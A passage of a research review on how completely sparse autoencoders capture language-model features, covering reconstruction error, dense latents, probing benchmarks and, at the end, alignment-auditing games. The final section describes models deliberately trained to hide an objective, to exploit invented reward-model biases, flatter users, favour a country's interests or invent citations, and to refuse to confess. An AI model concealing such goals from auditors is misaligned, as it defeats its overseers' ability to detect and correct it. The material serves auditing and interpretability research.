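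This is weak evidence that the groups encode beliefs. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would still have failed about 29% of the time. The test also compares several coordinates with a single latent. On the circle with eight latents, the full position would easily beat any one latent, even though the latents are plain tiles. Passing therefore shows that a group contains more information than its best latent, which matters for completeness, but not that it encodes a probability distribution. Levinson himself suggests that the group with the strongest result may just combine several overlapping distinctions.

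He also tried steering the model towards particular corners. The best group, which seems to track grammatical person, scored 0.419, but one random group reached 0.358. He calls his findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

### An eight-state variable planted in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, August 2026) describes a way to produce such labels. Jerpelea steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction followed a ring-shaped Markov chain. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average. The text looked fairly natural, and every token had a known hidden state.

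Steering never altered the model's stored context, so each new token depended only on the visible text and the current state. An ideal observer who knows the chain and Gemma's steered predictions can therefore calculate the exact probability of each state at every token. The observer's best guess was right 76.2% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible from the text alone.

Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents. A linear probe on its activations identified the state with an accuracy of 0.577, where the ceiling was 0.762 and chance was 0.125. The probe predicted the observer's full set of probabilities with an R² of 0.49. For a second model, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven, the accuracy was 0.52 and the R² was 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the accuracy comes from recognising the current state's effect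 on the text, and training on the ring adds a little.

The model also arranged the eight states partly in a ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change of state so that traces of an earlier state couldn't create a false ring. A circle in the true order explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

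Jerpelea probed the new model's activations but did not test an SAE's completeness. Someone could use his data to do so, by training an SAE on the new model and probing its latents, reconstruction and error for both the state and the observer's probabilities. The SAE's score should be compared with 0.577, not 0.762, because the gap between them comes from the model or the probe. The ring added only about 0.06 to accuracy, so accuracy alone could miss its loss. The probabilities just after a change of state would be a more sensitive target.

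The test might still overstate how well SAEs perform, because all eight states of the planted variable are directions that a published SAE had already found in Gemma.

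## What the reconstruction error contains

Every test so far began with someone choosing a variable, such as a chess piece or a first letter, but measuring the reconstruction error requires no such choice. Researchers know the activation X exactly on every token, so they can subtract the reconstruction X̂ to get the whole error, E = X − X̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call this error "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Its size and direction are easy to measure, but it has no labels, so interpreting it is much harder.

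### How predictable the error is

Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

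A linear probe on the activation predicted the squared length of the error with an R² of 0.70–0.95. The paper gives this range for every SAE, but also reports lower scores in the first and last few layers. After the first few layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss did much worse.

If the error is a sum of features that the SAE hasn't learned, a probe could predict its squared length. Suppose two missing features have orthogonal directions and fixed sizes of 3 and 4. The error's squared length is 9 when only the first is on, 16 when only the second is on, and 25 when both are. A probe that multiplies the first feature's value by 3 and the second's by 4, then adds the results, gives exactly these numbers. But a probe could also do well by recognising kinds of text that SAEs reconstruct poorly, so a predictable length is only indirect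 evidence of missing features.

Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, though less well as the difference in width grew. Training a second, wider SAE therefore doesn't give an auditor an independent check.

Predicting the whole error vector is harder than predicting its length. The R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as dictionary width or L0 increased.

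### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the error in two. Let M be the matrix that best predicts E from X. Leaving out the constant term,

linear error = MX

nonlinear error = E − MX

The SAE computes its reconstruction from the input activation X alone, so X fully determines the reconstruction error E. Calling part of E "nonlinear" means only that a linear map from X can't predict it.

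Suppose an activation has two entries. Feature A sets the first to 0, 1 or 2, each a third of the time. Feature B independently sets the second to 0 or 1, each half the time. The SAE has no latent for B, and its latent for A stays at zero unless A exceeds 1.5.

The second entry of the error is then B, which a linear map can copy from the activation. The first entry is 0, 1 and 0 when A is 0, 1 and 2. The best-fit line for those three points is flat, so the regression explains none of that variation. The missing feature contributes a variance of 1/4 and the badly encoded one contributes 2/9, so 53% of the error's variance is linear. The nonlinear error is 24% of the activation's variance.

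Linear error may contain features that the SAE hasn't learned. Even large SAEs lack some features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the model could list every London borough but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

### The part that more latents don't remove

Researchers at OpenAI had found that an SAE's error falls with the number of latents n roughly as

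error = c + a·n⁻ᵇ

where a, b and c are positive constants, so the error never drops below c, however wide the dictionary. They suggested that activations may contain something denser than SAE features, such as random noise.

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma models, at a fixed L0, widening the dictionary left nonlinear error at about the same share of the activation's variance. For example, a wider SAE might reduce total error from 20% of the variance to 15% by cutting linear error from 10% to 5%, while nonlinear error stays at 10%. If the wider SAE improved by learning more features, those features must have come from the linear part of the error.

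The evidence for a floor is weaker in other layers, where nonlinear error fell somewhat with width. It also fell in the middle layers when L0 rose, so the limit on active latents may cause much of it. If 300 features are active and the SAE can use only 60 latents, it has to drop most of the features, and which ones it drops depends on how strong the others are. That choice is a nonlinear function of the activation, like the threshold on A, and a wider dictionary doesn't remove it.

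A stronger encoder reduced the error only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that picks the latents for each token. This cut total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the amortisation gap probably isn't the main source of nonlinear error. The result doesn't rule out the limit on active latents as a cause, because the search used exactly as many latents on each token as the original SAE.

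Training an SAE on narrower text can also reduce linear error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of the same two Gemma models. Their SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of comparable size, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. Both results would be expected if a general SAE runs out of latents before it covers the rarer medical features.

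O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. This conclusion is too strong, because the remaining error was more nonlinear, and nonlinear error can also contain features. The paper is also unclear about whether the nonlinear error shrank. They describe it as smaller, but they also report that its share of the activation's total variance was higher. An auditor looking for an unspecified problem may also not know which domain to choose.

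### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether the split is meaningful. The first repeated the length prediction on each part, using 329 SAEs. The length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features.

In the second experiment, the researchers split the errors of one Gemma 2 9B SAE into linear and nonlinear parts, which were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Descriptions of the linear part's latents were about five percentage points better at predicting where those latents would activate. These differences are modest and come from a single SAE. The nonlinear part's latents were nearly as interpretable, so that part is unlikely to be pure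 noise.

The third test added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the model's lost accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

A more basic problem is that missing features can look nonlinear. Suppose the SAE reproduces some features perfectly and omits the rest, which supply a share q of the variance. If the missing features spread over the space's directions in the same way as the others, a linear map can't tell the two groups apart. Its best prediction of the error is simply qX, and it leaves

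nonlinear error = q(1 − q)

as a share of the activation's variance. With q = 0.2, the regression would label 16% of the variance nonlinear and only 4% linear, although the error consists entirely of ordinary features with their own directions.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and left out a growing share of the features. As that share, q, grew, the apparent nonlinear error rose and then fell in a parabola, like q(1 − q). They regard random directions as a poor stand-in for a language model's features. In a more realistic test, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as the data, removed some latents and added noise. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90.

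Real errors probably lie between the two cases. Under the formula, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1. In Gemma the cosine was about 0.5, so the SAEs do miss some directions more than others. Engels and colleagues used the same figure to show that the linear error isn't just shrinkage. But the more realistic test contained only features that an SAE had already learned, and the features it missed may overlap more.

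### One direction that hides the rest

A small error can also be small for the wrong reason. Language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, and these can put nearly all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to explained variance. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction, then

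total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where w was about 0.999, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. That leaves far more room for missing variables than most readers would infer from the 99.96% figure.

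The problem varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction held 97% of the variance, but only 3% once Delisle and Tan excluded the first token. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens, so their Llama results should be largely free of the problem. In Qwen, excluding the first token left the direction's share at 99.7%.

The dominant direction also distorts which latents look important. A TopK SAE can reproduce it with one latent or with several partly aligned ones whose other components cancel, and its loss does not favour the single latent. Each training run therefore finds a different set. Deleting one latent from such a set breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so these latents rank as the most important. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random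 latents.

Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in the other directions fell by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested, so most of that error has some other cause.

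### Dense latents and a dense channel

The dominant direction is an extreme case of a signal that is present on nearly every token. SAEs often have dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and are hard to label. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates these latents. They removed the space spanned by the dense latents from activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations.

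Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Together, the two latents in a pair represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, so one or the other is often active.

Some dense latents match simple known variables. Sun and colleagues found latents that tracked the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. At layer 25, another latent was active on 16% of tokens and affected the model's tendency to produce words starting with R. Of the 100 tokens it influenced most, 98 began with that letter.

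Others had no fixed meaning. One pair seemed to distinguish casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and asked a second model which latent's examples each output resembled. The second model gave no clear answer in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. A label based on examples from many texts would therefore miss what such a latent represents in any one of them.

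These results only partly support the paper's title. A group of dense latents can reflect a real signal even if the individual latents are arbitrary, as Delisle and Tan found for the dominant direction.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a linear channel alongside the SAE to carry dense signals. The channel passes 24 numbers with no sparsity limit. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%, and the remaining latents predicted labelled concepts better.

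The channel also carried a known variable, the topic of an exam question. Removing the channel's contribution lowered topic classification from 98.7% to chance, while deleting 2,048 topic-related latents from an ordinary SAE barely changed it, evidently because the ordinary SAE held many copies of the topic. The drop to chance is harder to interpret, because removing the channel's contribution also multiplied the model's loss by 7.5. A classifier can fail on activations that far from normal even if they still contain the topic, so training a new classifier on them would be a better test.

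Anyone auditing an SAE with such a channel also has to check whether the channel's 24 unlabelled numbers contain the variable in question, but so few numbers are easy to probe.

### Do the errors harm the model more than noise does?

Replacing a language model's activations with SAE reconstructions can make it worse at predicting text. O'Neill and colleagues cite an OpenAI result in which GPT-4, when run with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

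In 2024, Gurnee argued that SAE errors are "pathological" because they raise a model's loss more than random perturbations of the same length do. As Engels and colleagues recount, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replied that random perturbations were too easy a baseline. The effect disappeared when they instead perturbed activations along the difference between two real activations.

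The choice of baseline matters because a random perturbation lies mostly in directions that later layers ignore. Suppose later layers respond to changes in only 50 of an activation's 1,000 dimensions. A random perturbation would have about 5% of its squared length in those 50. The difference between two real activations would probably have much more there, and so would an error made of lost features. The reply therefore refutes the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. An error that does as much damage as a step towards a different input may well contain features the model needs.

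Some of the error may not help the model's predictions, however. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that gave better predictions than the original activations. It split each error into a part along a direction relevant to the prediction and a part perpendicular to that direction. Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33, so that part does affect the model's predictions. It could also hold a variable that an auditor cares about, even though leaving it out improves next-token prediction.

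The size of the error is also a poor predictor of other aspects of behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks, including the indirect object task. It used two measures of how badly the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. Unexplained variance was nearly uncorrelated with both measures (−0.11 to 0.03).

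### Error terms in circuits

The error causes particular trouble in circuit analysis, where researchers trace how latents in one layer affect latents in the next and finally the output. If they used only the reconstructions, they would be studying a degraded model. They therefore include the error at each location as an extra node, so that the latents and the error node sum to the original activation.

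Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model chooses "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher runs the same prompt with "key", then replaces one node at a time in the original run with its value from the "key" run. If replacing a latent for plural subjects lowers the model's preference for "are", that latent is part of the explanation. If replacing an error node has a large effect, information about the subject's number is passing through an unlabeled vector, and that step of the explanation is missing.

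Engels and colleagues describe the error terms in current circuits as large. They tried to explain the errors of one layer-20 SAE in Gemma 2 9B using SAE reconstructions from the model components that feed into that layer. Each reconstruction predicted 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so most of the error remained unexplained.

Errors also build up when SAEs replace several layers at once. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each layer that a linear map can predict from an earlier one, then trains SAEs on the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78–86% versus 82–90%), but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers together.

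### Looking for a known variable in the error

None of these measurements shows whether a particular variable is missing. A high R² for the error indicates where most of the error's variance comes from, so an SAE could miss a rare variable completely whether or not the error is highly predictable.

Finding a variable in the linear error doesn't prove that the SAE missed it. The linear error is MX, where X is the activation and M is a matrix. If M is invertible, MX contains the same information as X, including every variable the SAE kept. A probe could then find a word's first letter in the linear error even if the SAE has a perfect latent for that letter. Probing the full error can also mislead, because an L1 penalty can leave a copy of a captured feature there.

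Few researchers have tested the error for variables with known values. The clearest case is still *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, in which the error revealed fine-tuning documents better than the reconstruction did. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) suggests that the error can also contain information about refusal that the selected latents don't show.

Whether an SAE captures refusal may depend on its training text. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on chats had latents for refusal, but SAEs trained on a language model's pretraining text had none. Refusals are rare in ordinary web text, which probably explains the difference.

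## Labelled concepts in language models: SAE latents against probes

Refusal is one of many concepts that people can label in ordinary text. Others include sentiment, topic, grammar and harmful intent. Labels don't reveal a concept's true direction, so they can't test direction match, but they can test the other three meanings of completeness in a full-size language model. Researchers first train a probe on the activation to confirm that the concept is there to find. They can then compare it with:

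- A probe on all the latents, or on the reconstruction, which tests information.
- A probe on a few latents, which tests whether someone could read the concept from a short list of labels.
- The best single latent, which tests single-latent match.

Control requires a separate editing test.

### A latent for every London borough?

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran an early check at full scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They then searched only for single latents, one for each member of several known lists.

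For each concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman" was just specific enough to count, but "mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman" was not.

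In this test, the largest SAE had latents for about 60% of London's boroughs (about 19 of 32), although the model could name dozens of streets in many of them.

Frequency largely explained which concepts had a latent. Templeton and colleagues counted how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, using 100–200 concepts of each kind. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept at a frequency slightly below

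1 / (number of latents that are ever active)

About 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead, which left 12 million working ones. Its threshold was therefore roughly one mention in 12 million tokens, compared with one in a million for the smallest SAE. At that rate, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents. SAEs trained on synthetic data also learned common features first, but those features were known to be present. Claude's training data resembled the SAEs' data, so a rare element might lack a latent partly because Claude represents it weakly.

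This test can't measure what information the latents carry together. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even without a latent for the city itself. The test also provides little evidence of how reliable the latents are, because a latent needed to be active on only one phrase to count.

### 113 labelled datasets

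Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence implies another. They probed the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

The SAE probes used public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

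They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the baselines. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes can lower the result. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test, while the best baseline scores 0.90 and 0.89, the SAE probe is chosen and the recorded AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.88.

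With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions, in which they expected a short list of meaningful latents to help:

- With scarce data, they used between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- With imbalanced data, one class made up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
- With noisy data, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
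- With shifted data, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the eight shifted datasets.

When the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. These figures come from a smaller set of tasks. The paper gives its size as 60, although the percentages 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

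The results show that SAEs rarely help detect a concept when labels are available, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs are incomplete. An SAE that preserved every concept perfectly would still add nothing to a probe that already worked, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Their probes also used at most 128 latents. Scores rose as the probes used more latents, which suggests that some of the missing information was in latents the probes left out. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which probes on all the latents, with some other changes, beat last-token baselines on safety-related datasets.

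Newer SAE designs have improved little on older ones. Across eight designs published up to December 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND also made only a small gain on labelled concepts in October 2026.

### A living room in French

One of the shifted datasets shows how a latent with an accurate-looking label can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on all of them than on English, and it did not activate on the French version. An auditor who tested the latent only in English would conclude that the SAE had captured the concept.

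The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in performance on shifted data. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering task, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the relevant latents themselves didn't generalise.

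### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the labels make these comparisons less reliable. CoLA, a widely used dataset, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but had an AUC of only 0.76 against CoLA's labels. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that CoLA had labelled grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of CoLA's labels.

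On the sentences where the vote disagreed with CoLA, the latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was more accurate than a probe on the activation. The probes had probably learned to reproduce some of the errors in CoLA's labels. Using those labels as ground truth would have underestimated the latent's accuracy.

A latent can also score well on a label without representing the labelled concept. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The score therefore wasn't evidence that the SAE had a latent for machine-written text.

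Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed both problems by inspecting latents, but later found that an ordinary probe would have revealed them too. For the second problem, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a more in-depth test of a single concept, harmful intent. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model complied.

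The researchers made the task hard by disguising the requests. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a word count. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. Through an SAE latent for question marks, the researchers also found a flaw in an early version of the data, where only the harmless examples contained questions. They then removed such formatting differences.

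The linear probe on the activation had an AUC of 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. Most single latents couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chats closed about half of the gap.

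The probe on the reconstruction is the most informative about completeness because it can use every latent, so it can't fail just because the concept is spread across many of them. Its shortfall on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048, a result the post describes as "slightly" worse in one place and "significantly" worse in another. The difference is large in terms of errors, since the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rises from about 0.1% to about 5%. Further SAE training on chats reduced the shortfall only to 0.039.

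Smith and colleagues infer that the SAE discards relevant information. That is plausible, but the reconstruction probe, which was almost perfect on the familiar prompts it was trained on, may instead have learned a cue that doesn't work on new ones. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If it were nearly perfect on held-out examples, that would show that the reconstructions still contain the information.

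The poor results for small groups of latents have more possible causes. The SAE might lack some of the directions that make up harmful intent, or might have learned them badly. Harmful intent might also not be a simple combination of a few features, or the latents for accidental patterns might be as good as the relevant ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probes don't test completeness. Even if an SAE broke activations into understandable latents "with nothing missing", a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that a large gap between the two kinds of probe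 still suggests the SAEs haven't found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or because the SAEs are poor.

Marks is right about probes on a few latents, but his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction were missing nothing, it would equal the activation, and probes on the two would perform identically.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

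*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests control with the kind of causal editing that Korznikov and colleagues used. It covers five kinds of entity, each with several known attributes. For example, it lists the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities.

If a method has isolated "continent", copying that part of the activation from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the model's output for Paris's continent to Asia but leave its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the others stay the same (isolation).

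| What the edit replaces in Llama2-7B | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, so the SAE's edits were slightly worse on this measure than leaving the model alone.

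Some of this has causes other than a failure to separate attributes. The SAE edits deleted the reconstruction error, which could change answers that should have stayed the same. The SAE was an early L1 design with 16,384 latents. A classifier chose its latents by how well they predicted the attribute, whereas the DAS methods trained their directions on the editing task itself. SAEBench's version of RAVEL is fairer to SAEs in this respect because it learns which latents to swap. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on it and scores were highest with more than 400 active latents, well above the usual range.

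A perfect score may also be impossible. All five supervised methods struggled to separate a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If the model doesn't store the attributes in each pair separately, an SAE that keeps them together hasn't lost any information.

### Concepts that nobody specified

All these tests use concepts that someone has already named. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have the least to offer for such concepts, so losing to probes there is weak evidence about how well they serve their main use. A probe needs a concept and labelled examples, so it can't list candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, whereas an SAE produces thousands.

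SAEs can also be used to generate hypotheses from labelled text. To learn what makes people click on headlines, for example, a researcher trains an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, finds the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Movva and colleagues found that this method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives did, including asking a language model directly, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

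Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming couplets provides another example. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Further experiments confirmed that the model was planning ahead. A researcher would probably not have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem.

The strongest part of the argument is that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. For example, a latent described as "mentions of protests" might be active on only 60% of headlines about protests, which would make it a poor detector. But it may still correlate with clicks well enough for the researcher to notice it. The researcher can then label every headline for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, which would also catch a wrong description.

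Peng and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs are useless for known concepts. The 2026 version of their paper cites increasingly positive results there, including work by Arad and colleagues on steering models with better-chosen latents.

### Does discovery need completeness?

Checking hypotheses catches false ones but doesn't reveal missing ones. If ten concepts affect clicks and the SAE has usable latents for six, the researcher may confirm all six and see no sign of the other four. That result is a success for someone who wants new ideas, but not for someone who needs to know that nothing else affects clicks.

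The missing concepts are also likely to be mostly rare ones, as they were in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a general SAE will tend to have latents for concepts that are common in its training data. Training the SAE on the texts under study, as in the headline example, should help, because concepts that are rare on the web may be common in those texts.

Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability is worth much more than approximate interpretability. He attributes only about 35% of the field's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. One example is the biased classifier in the SCR test, where researchers could delete the latents labelled as gender-related without any examples of female professors or male nurses. But this use also needs completeness, at least for gender,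 because any gender latent they miss will keep influencing the classifier.

When there is a known outcome, such as clicks on headlines, researchers can partly check for missing concepts by comparing how well the original vectors and the discovered concepts predict it. If the vectors do clearly better on new headlines, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, although the difference won't show what is missing. If the two do equally well, a rare concept could still be missing, because it would barely affect average accuracy.

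## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

A safety auditor has no list of labelled concepts to work from, because the problem may be one that nobody has thought of. Researchers imitate this situation with an auditing game. A red team trains a model, called a model organism, to have a specific unwanted behaviour, and a blue team has to find the behaviour without being told what it is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) presents these games as a way to test whether an audit finds every problem, which an ordinary audit can't show because nobody knows what problems there were to find.

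This test has much less ground truth than the earlier ones, since a model organism has one planted fact and a chess position has 768 known properties. The blue team may also use conversation, training data or the model's internals, so its success or failure doesn't show whether an SAE had a latent for the behaviour. Measuring what the SAE contributes requires repeating the same investigation with and without it. People can't do this because they know the answer after the first attempt, so most recent studies use language model agents as the investigators.

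### A hidden objective and an invented study

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its target as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained in two stages. First, the model read documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator must find the common cause of these odd behaviours, not just list them.

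Three of the four human teams won. *When AI Snitches*, a summary by the software vendor Maxim AI, reports that those three had the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only send it prompts. The winners used SAEs among other methods, but they also found the documents about the invented study, so their success doesn't show whether the SAEs were necessary.

Anthropic's agents later played the same game repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may win less often on an unfamiliar model.

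The SAE's contribution depended heavily on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. They worry that the first SAE was mainly a complicated way of searching for those documents. Such a search would be little help in a real audit if the incriminating documents were very rare or didn't exist.

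A 2026 repeat of the test used an SAE trained only on generic text, at a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably raise the agents' win rate, whether or not the agents had access to the training data. In their reports, the agents cited latents for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. The SAE thus helped them find individual preferences, which they could also have found by talking to the model, but not the bias behind those preferences.

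Win rates also depend on where the investigator searches. Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there, but the Oxford documents were in the pretraining text.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool might do well on one model organism because of how that model was trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

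The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times per model, for 896 runs per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. With each of these tools, a second model wrote a large batch of varied prompts and the agent read the target's responses. None of the three required access to activations.

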